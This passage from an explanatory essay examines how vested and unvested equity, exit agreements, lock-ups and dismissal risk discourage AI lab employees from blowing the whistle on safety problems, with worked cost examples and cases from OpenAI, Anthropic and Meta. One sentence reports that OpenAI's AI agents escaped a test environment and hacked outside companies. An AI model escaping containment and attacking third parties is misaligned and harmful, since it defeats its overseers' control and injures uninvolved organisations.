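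A confidential report to a regulator barely changes r, because rivals may never hear about it. A public complaint about one company's failed test might lower it somewhat, since a rival could admire her honesty and still worry about what she would say about its own tests. Criticising the whole industry probably lowers it most. Coxon said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, which ruled out the two employers he knew best, though he may not have wanted an offer from another developer anyway. He left the AI industry altogether, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*.

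Replacement offers most help the staff who were least likely to lose their jobs for speaking. An employee can improve her position by signing with a rival before she speaks, but she then has a new unvested grant to lose and an employer that may not welcome the publicity. A safety non-profit or a government testing institute might be glad to hire her after a public statement, but neither could offer her shares to replace the ones she lost.

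## Taking back vested equity: OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees who resign usually keep their vested equity. But before May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. In the cost formula, V is that equity and c is the chance that the company would take it.

### How the exit terms worked

At the time, OpenAI paid staff in profit participation units, which its exit papers called "units". Vox, which obtained the papers, reported that departing employees had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. A release of claims is a promise not to sue the employer over what happened during the job, and employers often ask departing employees to sign one.

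Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported that OpenAI also required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. They could lose their vested equity if they refused to make this promise or later broke it. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it.

The senior colleague in the earlier example has $2 million of unvested equity and $3 million of vested equity. If she had left OpenAI on these terms, she would have lost the unvested equity whatever she did. Whether she kept the vested equity would have depended on what she signed and what she said afterwards.

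| Her choice | What she could say | Her $3 million of vested equity |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and stay silent | No criticism, and nothing about the agreement | She keeps it |
| Sign and criticise later | Any criticism breaks the agreement | OpenAI could cancel it |
| Refuse to sign | Criticism, but no confidential information | OpenAI could cancel it after 60 days |

In an ordinary severance deal, the employer offers something new in return for the departing employee's promises. An employee who turns down $100,000 of severance pay misses out on that money but keeps everything she has already earned. OpenAI offered only the units that had already vested. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

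Departing employees also had little time to decide. In two cases Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, an OpenAI representative repeated the seven-day deadline. Another employee, who asked for two more weeks, received a warning that not signing "could impact your equity". A week is little time to find a lawyer, and an employee without one cannot easily judge whether a court would let the company carry out the threat.

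OpenAI could also reduce the vested equity of people it dismissed to zero. The incorporation documents of the company that held staff equity allowed this "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". Current staff therefore also risked losing vested equity, even if they had never promised to stay silent. Suppose a public statement gave the colleague an 80% chance of dismissal, and she thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI would use this power if it dismissed her. Her expected loss would be $1.2 million of vested equity on top of $1.6 million of unvested equity.

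### Blocking sales instead of cancelling equity

One former employee declined to sign the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then sent him new papers, which instead warned that if he did not sign, he could not take part in future tender offers or other share sales the company arranged.

At a listed company, the threat of exclusion would matter little, because a former employee could sell her shares on the stock market. At OpenAI, the colleague would still own her $3 million in equity, but she would have to wait for the company to list or be acquired. If she thought there was a 40% chance that her equity would be worthless by then, exclusion would mean an expected loss of $1.2 million, not counting the delay.

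Exclusion therefore costs her less than cancellation, but a company may be more willing to use it, because it only has to leave her out of a sale and can still truthfully say, as Vox pointed out, that it has never taken anyone's vested equity. An OpenAI spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. A leaver could not safely treat that expectation as a promise.

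Control over sales also affects how long the threat to cancel equity lasts, because OpenAI cannot cancel units the colleague has already sold. Assuming a flat price, if she could sell 20% of her remaining units in each year's tender offer and did so, she would have about $1.5 million at stake after three years. If she could not sell at all, she would have $3 million at stake.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

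Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than people). He refused to sign the exit agreement.

In an online discussion that simeon_c, a forum user, had started about compensating him, Kokotajlo said the equity he gave up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. When another user asked what that meant, he confirmed that the family had given up $85 for every $15 it had left. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at about $2 million, which would have left the family with roughly $350,000.

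He wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, but he had no particular disclosure in mind and was not yet sure what he would say. He was also a little scared of media attention. He believed he was giving up about $2 million for the freedom to voice opinions. He still could not reveal the company's secrets, because he remained bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining.

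simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work could repay part of his loss, to encourage others to refuse as well. Another participant thought the money would do more good in a legal challenge, because a court might well refuse to let OpenAI take vested equity. Compensation would have helped one person at a time. A court ruling against the term would have lowered c for every former employee, including those who had already signed and could not say so.

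### How OpenAI withdrew the terms

Piper's article appeared on 17 May 2024, the same week that Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources close to the company understood this to be a change of policy. The spokesperson, when asked whether it was, said only that the statement reflected reality.

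Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted an apology the next day. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that the company had never clawed any back. He accepted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it.

On 22 May, Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation documents, which contained broad powers over staff equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for the delay.

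On 23 May, OpenAI told its former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). By the terms of this message, Kokotajlo had not lost his units after all. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from their existing promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the leaver.

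Whether Altman knew about the equity provision is still disputed. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later declared in a court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. The declaration supported a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and by then Markov worked at Anthropic, a competitor. Altman's signature is stronger evidence that he knew, although chief executives do sign long legal documents without reading every clause.

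Executives who had deliberately chosen the term would presumably have been more willing to enforce it than executives who had overlooked it. But whatever Altman knew, the emails to departing employees show that at least some people at OpenAI were using the threat to get signatures.

### Why an unused threat can silence people

OpenAI has never taken back vested equity, but that may be only because people were too afraid of losing it to speak up, as Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* also argues. A record of no dismissals may have the same explanation.

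The clean record would be useful evidence about c only if many people had refused to sign or broken their promise. If OpenAI would have cancelled the equity in half of such cases, the chance of a clean record would be 50% with one such person, 12.5% with three and about 0.1% with ten. The number of people who refused or broke their promise is not public, but Vox reported that most former employees gave in.

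An employee leaving in 2023 could not consult this record, because OpenAI had not yet said publicly that it had never cancelled anyone's equity, and people who had signed the agreement could not discuss it. She had to estimate c from a contract that stated the penalty and company emails that repeated it. Kokotajlo appears to have assumed that speaking freely would almost certainly cost him about $2 million, but it ended up costing him little or nothing.

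Even a low estimate of c can be enough to keep someone quiet when V is large. If the colleague trusted OpenAI's managers and put the chance of enforcement at only 5%, speaking would still cost her an expected $150,000 of vested equity. To bring that below $50,000, she would have to put the chance under 1.7%. That would take a lot of confidence in how OpenAI would treat her, because the promise was for life and the managers might be different people in five years.

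Because the exit agreements were secret, a recruit or a regulator might reasonably have taken a former employee's silence about OpenAI's safety work to mean that she had no serious complaints. Piper wrote that people speculated about the May 2024 resignations because no former employees were talking.

The May 2024 message should have lowered c much further than a clean record could, because OpenAI had made a specific written promise to each former employee, and breaking it would have been embarrassing and probably expensive in court. But the message dealt with cancelling vested units, and Vox argued that OpenAI still needed to commit to letting former staff sell their equity whether or not they had signed a document or criticised the company.

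### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter calling on companies to accept criticism about risk. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, and the other two were from Google DeepMind. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

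The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was too narrow because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism about risk, and would not retaliate for such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit".
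2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided that staff protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

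The first principle would bring c close to zero for safety speech. Its term "hindering" is also broad enough to include exclusion from tender offers, which a ban on cancelling equity would not cover. William Saunders, a signatory who had left OpenAI, explains in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that this principle concerns public information and personal opinions. It would not have let anyone publish a confidential test result.

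The fourth principle would allow employees to disclose confidential information in some cases, and companies had more reason to resist it. An employee could be wrong about the risk or reveal details that help a competitor or someone planning an attack. The signatories partly met this objection by agreeing that staff should first use an anonymous process if the company had set up an adequate one. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed.

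All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, 12 days after the company had released former staff from their promises. Five former employees, who no longer had jobs there to lose, signed by name. The group is small, and two other former employees also withheld their names, but the pattern fits the formula because the release lowered c without changing p, the chance of dismissal.

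### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI's agreements may also have discouraged staff from going to the government. In a letter dated 1 July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked Gary Gensler, chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to enforce the agency's rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. They referred to a formal complaint they had recently filed, according to AP's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* (2024).

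The allegations went beyond OpenAI's exit agreements. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) describes a seven-page letter objecting to the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements, which the whistleblowers said could have led to penalties for workers who raised concerns with federal regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley obtained the letter and wrote to Altman on 1 August, concerned that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures (Grassley, 2024).

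A broad ban on disclosure can deter reports even if no court would enforce it. An employee may not know that the law makes an exception for regulators, and she may not want to pay a lawyer to find out. If she believes a report to the SEC has a 10% chance of costing her $3 million, she will weigh an expected loss of $300,000 when deciding whether to report, even if she is wrong about the risk.

### What developers' policies allow now

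Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that his company had also included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the US. He said the company had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them since 1 June, and would not enforce old ones against anyone raising safety concerns. Someone who refused to sign a severance agreement with these terms would have lost severance pay, which is usually worth far less than several years of vested equity.

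McCandlish also said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that some earlier agreements had been unclear about this. At least one signatory objected that their agreement had explicitly banned them from mentioning it. Anthropic replied that it was not denying having used confidential agreements, and that everyone could now talk about having signed one. Anthropic's agreements had therefore been confidential, like OpenAI's, but had not threatened vested equity.

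Later evidence comes mainly from two non-profits. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) campaigns for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute grades developers on safety, using public documents and their survey answers. The table combines the publication record in AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) with scores out of ten from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The middle score is for stating explicitly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports. The last score is for protecting staff who responsibly go to the media when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

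| Developer | Whistleblowing policy public in January 2026 | Exceptions to confidentiality and non-disparagement terms | Protection for going public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, on breaches of its safety framework | 9 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 7 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 9 | 10 |
| Meta | No | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | No | 0 | 0 |

The institute gives zero when it finds no information, so a zero does not prove that a company silences its staff. Outsiders also cannot always check the wording behind a high score. For example, the institute lists Google's own survey answers as its evidence for that company. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that in an earlier round, Google pointed to its public code of conduct and said that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing.

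OpenAI (2026) published its current Raising Concerns Policy in January. Staff may report to an outside authority, such as the SEC or Congress, without telling the company first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate against those who report in good faith. The policy does not cover non-disparagement or equity, so former staff still have to rely on OpenAI's May 2024 promises about both. Its general definition of covered personnel also leaves out former employees, who appear only in the European Union appendix. In most countries, the policy therefore does little for the people the old exit terms targeted.

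Speaking to outside evaluators or the press remains riskier. OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including media leaks, as misconduct. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that confidentiality agreements still bar current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. A former employee can now say that the company takes too many risks, but she may still break her contract if she publishes test results to prove it.

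AIWI judged the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's, but warned that OpenAI's promises against retaliation were not legally binding beyond what the law already requires. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most OpenAI staff work at will, which means the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason.

Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its whistleblowing policy was not public. It has since published one that covers reports of failures to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will test and safeguard its models. The zero score for going public means the institute found no protection there for an employee who takes such a report to a newspaper. McCandlish's promise not to enforce old non-disparagement terms would help a former employee who criticises Anthropic's safety work, but it would not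 stop the company from dismissing a current employee who does the same.

Neither non-profit found a published xAI policy on the subject. Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, after she wrote a critical memoir. It obtained an emergency arbitration order that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta's defence is that she signed the agreement voluntarily, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025).

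Her case concerns a memoir, not AI safety, but a similar order could deter an AI researcher for longer than the loss of vested equity. OpenAI could have cancelled the colleague's $3 million only once, and would then have had no vested equity left to threaten to cancel. At $50,000 a breach, a researcher under such an order would owe $3 million after 60 breaches, and another $50,000 for every further interview.

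## How owning shares affects willingness to report problems

An employee who owns shares in her company loses money when bad news lowers the share price, even if she keeps her job and her equity. This loss is the term dH in the cost formula. For the senior colleague with $5 million of equity, a 1% fall in the price meant a loss of $50,000.

Her colleagues own shares too. Suppose 1,000 of them hold $5 million each. The same 1% fall costs them $50 million in total. If she minds a dollar of their losses one-hundredth as much as a dollar of her own, the effect on her is like losing another $500,000, which is more than the $400,000 of unvested equity she expected to lose in the first worked example.

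Colleagues with money at stake may also ask an employee who raises a concern to wait, or refuse to confirm what she says. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found in a laboratory experiment that the prospect of social judgement could raise or lower whistleblowing, depending on the circumstances. Shared ownership probably makes colleagues more likely to disapprove of her, whatever outsiders think.

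But shareholders also gain when someone stops a problem before it ruins the company. Researchers have tried to find out which effect is stronger, mostly by studying accounting fraud.

### Stock options at firms that misreported their accounts

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) studies firms whose shareholders had sued them over misstated accounts. It examines whether these firms gave ordinary staff more stock options during the misreporting, and whether those options kept staff from reporting it.

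The study covered 784 class actions against 663 firms between 1996 and 2011, according to Posner's summary for the law firm Cooley. The table shows the average options granted to rank-and-file staff as a percentage of each company's outstanding shares.

| Firms and period | Options granted |
|---|---|
| Misreporting firms, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Misreporting firms, during it | 2.49% |
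| Misreporting firms, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Control firms | 1.62% |

Misreporting firms granted about 54% more options than the control firms while the misreporting lasted. But their grants were already high before it began. If the control firms' grants were steady over time, about 0.55 points of the 0.87-point gap predated the misreporting. Only the 0.32-point rise fits the idea that firms granted options to keep employees quiet.

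Call and colleagues then compared misreporting firms that faced a whistleblower's allegation with those that did not. During the violation, firms without an allegation granted options averaging 2.44% of outstanding shares, 78% more than the 1.37% at firms with one. Staff at firms without an allegation also held more options in total, equal to 6.14% of outstanding shares compared with 3.47%.

These differences are large and in the direction the cost formula predicts. Call and colleagues still described their evidence as "circumstantial", because they could not observe why employees spoke or kept quiet. Sloan (2016), discussing the paper, agreed and found the results puzzling in several respects.

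### Other explanations for the gap

Options may cause misreporting as well as help hide it, because staff who profit from a higher share price have a reason to help inflate it. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that firms managed their reported earnings more when they increased rank-and-file option pay, through business decisions such as when to spend or sell more than through accounting adjustments. The link was weaker where monitoring was more intense. On this account, staff with many options have more to hide, even though firms do not grant options to silence them.

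Whistleblowing could also affect the option figures. Suppose two firms start misreporting in the same year and both grant a few more options each year. An employee exposes the first firm after one year, while the second misreports for four. The second firm will have granted more options by the time its misreporting ends, even if the options had no effect on anyone's decision to speak.

The two groups of firms may also have differed in other ways. Young, fast-growing companies often pay in options because they are short of cash, and a company with 200 employees has fewer potential whistleblowers than one with 20,000. Comparing each firm's grants with its own earlier grants deals with some of these differences, but it does not explain why whistleblowers appeared at some misreporting firms and not others.

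The sample also contains only misreporting that led to a lawsuit. If options kept employees at some firms so quiet that nobody discovered the fraud, the sample omits those firms, and the true effect is larger than the study's estimate. The whistleblowers in the study went to regulators or the media, so an employee who told her manager and got the accounts corrected would not appear, even though internal reports are probably the most common way employees raise safety concerns.

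Accounting fraud also threatens a share price unusually directly, because the price depends on the false figures. If a company has overstated its profits by a quarter, revealing this could cut its value by a similar amount. A failed safety test at an AI developer may hardly affect its share price unless the failure delays a product or leads to an accident. Some investors might even see a dangerous ability as a sign of a powerful model. The share price is therefore probably a weaker influence on whether employees with equity report AI safety concerns than on whether they report accounting fraud.

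When the share price falls, options also lose a larger percentage of their value than the RSUs that many AI employees hold. If the price falls from $100 to $90, an RSU loses 10% of its value. An option to buy at $80 that the employee can exercise immediately falls from $20 to $10, losing half its value.

### An experiment on vesting and share prices

An experiment avoids many of these problems because the researcher assigns each participant's kind of equity. Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, recruited 211 people who had received stock options from an employer. Most were managers or executives.

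Each participant read about a department manager who discovers that a division manager keeps recording ordinary expenses as assets, which inflates the company's earnings. The department manager receives about 80% of yearly pay in stock options. Participants rated how likely they would be to report the division manager through an anonymous hotline, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

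Scheetz and colleagues varied when the manager could exercise the options and at what price. The first quarter of the options became available either the next day or in four years, with another quarter each year after that. The share price was always $30, but the options let the manager buy at either $20, which made the options valuable, or $40, which made exercising them pointless for now. The table shows the average ratings.

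| First options vest | Can buy at $20 (valuable) | Can buy at $40 (not yet valuable) |
|---|---|---|
| The next day | 6.04 | 5.45 |
| In four years | 5.49 | 5.80 |

The highest rating is in the top left, where the manager is a day away from valuable equity, though a simple reading of the cost formula implies it should be the lowest. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people think more clearly about concrete, immediate stakes and act to stop the damage to the company.

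Participants may instead have planned to sell before the price fell. Among those whose options vested the next day, 65% said they would sell their stock on discovering the problem. When asked, 85% of participants said they realised this was insider trading, which is illegal. But people who planned to sell were no more likely than others to say they would report, so this explanation is not well supported either.

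The differences are also fragile. Scheetz and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and found a 3.4% probability that an interaction between vesting and price this strong would arise by chance. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 7%, above the usual 5% threshold. The interaction was clearer after they adjusted for work experience, self-interest and people's tendency to give flattering answers. Even so, vesting and price explained less than 2% of the variation in ratings.

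A control group of 216 people gave an average rating of 5.85 and the options group gave 5.69, a difference that was not statistically significant. Scheetz and colleagues took this as support for Sloan's doubts about Call and colleagues' conclusion, but the support is weak because 57% of the control group had also held stock options at some point.

An AI employee's situation is probably closest to the bottom left of the table, where the equity is valuable but will take years to vest. Its rating of 5.49 was among the lowest, but still means most people said they would report. However, the fraud was imaginary, the hotline was anonymous, and none of their own money was at risk. An employee deciding whether to accuse her own managers in public has much more to fear.

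### Restricted stock and rewards for whistleblowers

In an experiment reported in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) compared managers who had restricted stock, which cannot be sold until a set time or event, with managers who could sell their stock freely. They examined how each group responded to large rewards for whistleblowing.

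When large rewards for reporting were available, restricted stock could make managers more likely to report than unrestricted stock. Without large rewards, restricted stock could make the reporting system less effective. Rose and colleagues pointed out that managers with unrestricted stock can sell it before anyone reveals the problem, so they have a reason to sell and stay silent. Managers with restricted stock have to bear the fall in price, and a reward can compensate them for that loss.

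If a manager has $2 million of restricted stock and revealing a fraud would lower its value by 20%, reporting the fraud would cost her $400,000 unless she received a reward. The SEC pays eligible whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects for breaches of securities law. If it collected $10 million, she would receive $1 million to $3 million, which is more than her loss.

Most AI safety concerns resemble the case without a reward. A company that releases a model on old test results may have broken no securities law, so the SEC would have no penalty to share with a whistleblower. An employee might qualify for a reward if the company had misled investors about the tests, but she would have to wait for an investigation with an uncertain outcome. The experiment therefore suggests that shares that staff cannot yet sell are more likely to discourage them from raising safety concerns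 than to encourage them, although it measured managers' responses to a hypothetical case.

*Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022) found that people in public companies tended to be more willing to report problems when their restricted stock took longer to vest, while people in private companies were more willing when it vested sooner. If that holds for AI developers, long vesting is a greater deterrent to raising safety concerns before a company goes public than after.

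### What a 1% fall costs Anthropic's staff

Anthropic moved from private to public ownership on 19 November 2026. The offering covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026).

Compton reported $232 billion of equity for the company's roughly 5,300 employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) derives that total by multiplying two figures in the prospectus by the offering price.

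| Type of equity | Number of shares | Value at $83 | Cost of a 1% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock options | 1.774 billion | $147.3 billion | $1.47 billion |
| Unvested RSUs | 1.027 billion | $85.2 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Total | 2.801 billion | $232.5 billion | $2.32 billion |

A 1% fall in the share price therefore costs the holders a total of about $2.3 billion, or an average of $439,000 per employee. Staff would have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise all the options, but this barely affects the calculation because the average exercise price is only $2.91, so each option loses almost exactly as much as a share.

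The total is only a rough measure of what staff own, because it leaves out shares that employees already hold outright and may include options held by former employees. Holdings are also very unequal, which the average doesn't show. Someone who joined in 2021 may have a hundred times as much equity as a recent recruit.

The RSUs matter most to an employee who fears dismissal, because their holders had not yet worked long enough to keep them. They averaged $16.1 million per employee at the offering price, compared with $6.1 million in the accounting figure, which uses grant-date prices. If speaking up carried a 20% chance of dismissal, an employee with the average RSU holding would face an expected loss of $3.2 million. An employee with the average amount of equity would lose $439,000 if her disclosure lowered the share price by 1%.

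A disclosure would also be only one of many things affecting the share price. The first public trade was at $111.50, and the shares closed at $81.91 on 24 November, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). On paper, that fall cost holders of the options and RSUs about $83 billion in four trading days, roughly 36 times the cost of a 1% fall. An employee whose report lowered the price slightly during such a week could reasonably doubt that anyone would notice, though colleagues who had just lost so much might also be less forgiving.

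Public warnings may have little effect on the share price. Ten weeks before the listing, news of Jacob Coxon's resignation had reached more than 100 million people. Anthropic still sold its shares for $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had marketed them at on 10 November. Nobody knows what the price would have been without his warning, but there is no obvious sign that the warning did lasting damage to it. News of a specific failed test or a cancelled launch might have a larger effect.

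### Waiting for the next chance to sell

Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina (2026), *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Together, staff and the other insiders covered by the same release could sell up to 315 million shares that day, worth $26 billion at the offering price.

The rest of the lock-up ends in stages. According to MarketWatch, holders may sell up to 303 million more shares from 15 December, another 303 million from 5 January, 353 million from 19 January and 353 million from 2 February. These figures include investors' shares as well as staff's. After Anthropic publishes its annual results, holders may sell a further 1.7 billion shares, and more will be released over the following year.

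Each date gives holders a reason to want good news, or at least no bad news, just before it. If a disclosure in early December lowered the price by 3%, anyone waiting to sell on 15 December would receive 3% less. Across all 303 million shares, the difference would be about $750 million at the offering price. A manager might therefore ask a worried employee to hold her report for another week or two, and with so many dates, there would soon be a new reason to wait.

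A lock-up that ended on a single day would concentrate that pressure on one date. Staggering the releases makes each one less important, but colleagues spend longer waiting to sell. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reports that the company had also considered longer lock-ups than usual.

### Preset selling plans

If an employee of a listed company learns about a serious safety problem that would matter to investors, she generally cannot lawfully sell her shares until the information is public. If she sells and then reports the problem, the company can accuse her of insider trading, which would damage her credibility and could give the company a good reason to dismiss her.

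A preset selling plan could protect an employee who owns shares and wants to report a problem. Under a US rule called 10b5-1, insiders can set the dates, amounts and prices of their share sales in advance. Her shares then sell on schedule whatever she learns later, so she can speak up without anyone suspecting that she timed a sale to avoid a loss.

In July 2026 Anthropic discussed requiring all staff to sell their shares through preset plans, according to 董's article *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, which cited a report by The Information. The company reportedly wanted to keep sharing information freely with employees without exposing them to insider trading accusations, and the plans would also spread out their sales. The requirement would have been unusual, since only 13% of companies in the S&P 100, a group of large US listed firms, required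 or encouraged even directors and executives to trade exclusively through preset plans.

Anthropic had not made a decision at the time. In August, Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* still described the idea as one the company had considered. No later report shows that Anthropic adopted it, so its staff may not be selling this way.

Such a requirement would have had a modest effect on the incentive to delay a report. Suppose an employee's plan sells $100,000 of shares a month, and her report would lower the price by 3%. Each month she waits saves her $3,000, which is far too little to matter to someone with millions in equity. The plans were also supposed to preserve openness within the company, which might matter more, because employees can only report problems they know about. If a listed company tries to prevent insider trading by no longer telling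 most of its staff about test results, fewer people will be able to object.

### When selling makes it easier to speak

Being able to sell shares can also make staff more willing to raise concerns, because the company cannot take back the cash and a fall in the share price does not reduce it. For the senior colleague in the first worked example, selling all $3 million of her vested equity would cut the expected cost of speaking up from $1.95 million to about $0.42 million.

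Almost all of that reduction comes from the contract that made her vested equity conditional on her silence. Without that condition, her expected cost is only $0.45 million before she sells, and selling lowers it by $30,000. Access to tender offers and public markets therefore matters most at companies that can still take back vested equity or block its sale.

Selling may also make the colleague more willing to report problems because it gives her money for living expenses, which unsold shares in a private company can't cover. The formula leaves out this effect. If she spends $150,000 a year, $3 million in cash would support her for 20 years, before tax and investment returns. She could then afford a long dispute with her employer or a much lower-paid job at a non-profit.

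Some Anthropic staff could sell shares well before the listing. In February 2026 the company opened a sale that let staff sell $5–6 billion of equity to outside investors, at a valuation of around $350 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. Current and former staff were eligible if they had worked there for at least a year. Newer employees therefore had to rely on their salaries and savings if they wanted to leave.

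However, an employee who sells all her vested shares may still have millions of dollars of unvested RSUs, which give her a reason to stay. Selling also weakens any financial reason she has to prevent an accident, because she would no longer lose money on the shares she sold. This applies to leaders too. Novaknown reported that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders sold about $280 million of shares in the offering.

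Anthropic's staff have some influence that does not depend on how much equity they own. The company's registration statement created Class E shares for employees other than the co-founders. Anthropic says these shares have no economic value and carry votes only on limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help it balance profit with its public mission. Staff could in principle use their votes to support safety measures without disclosing anything. But many of them also hold valuable equity and may not want to vote for measures that would lower its price.

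### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. If governments acted on it, the growth of the signatories' own companies could slow.

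The statement appeared on 28 July. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and by 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and elsewhere, and included senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Many presumably held equity, given how these companies pay. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, so its staff had a financial reason to avoid alarming investors.

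Owning equity does not prevent staff from saying publicly that AI development may need to slow down. But signing this statement carried very little risk. The signatories did not accuse any company of wrongdoing or reveal confidential information, and they asked for measures that would apply across the industry, so that no developer would fall behind by slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and OpenAI supported its aim in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

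Altman had also become more open to the idea. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. He later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An OpenAI employee who signed was therefore agreeing with her chief executive and chief scientist, and could reasonably think that signing added almost nothing to her chance of being dismissed.

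By comparison, the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, which criticised how the companies treated their own staff, drew only 13 signatures, four of them from current OpenAI employees who withheld their names. The difference is consistent with people speaking up more readily when they risk less, although concern about AI had also grown in the two years between the letters.

Even the 2026 statement attracted only a minority of staff. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees in 2025, and Anthropic had 5,300 in September 2026. The number of signatories was about one-seventh of that combined workforce, and the true share of employees who signed was lower because some signatories worked elsewhere. Some employees who did not sign will have disagreed with the statement or never seen it. To find out whether equity held any of them back, a researcher would need to compare signing rates among colleagues with similar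 jobs and views but very different amounts of unvested equity.

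## Dismissal and legal protection for those who speak

Dismissal for any reason ends vesting, so a company can take unvested equity from an employee who speaks without having a contract term about speech. If the researcher in the earlier example tells a newspaper at month 18 about the tests her company plans to skip, and the company dismisses her, she loses $1.5 million of unvested shares even if her grant agreement never mentions criticism or the press.

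OpenAI's 2024 promises about vested units do not reduce this loss, which is pU in the cost formula. The law can reduce it by forbidding the company to dismiss an employee for speaking, which should lower p, or by making the company pay for what she lost. Either way, someone usually has to establish why the company dismissed her.

### Why outsiders can rarely test the stated reason

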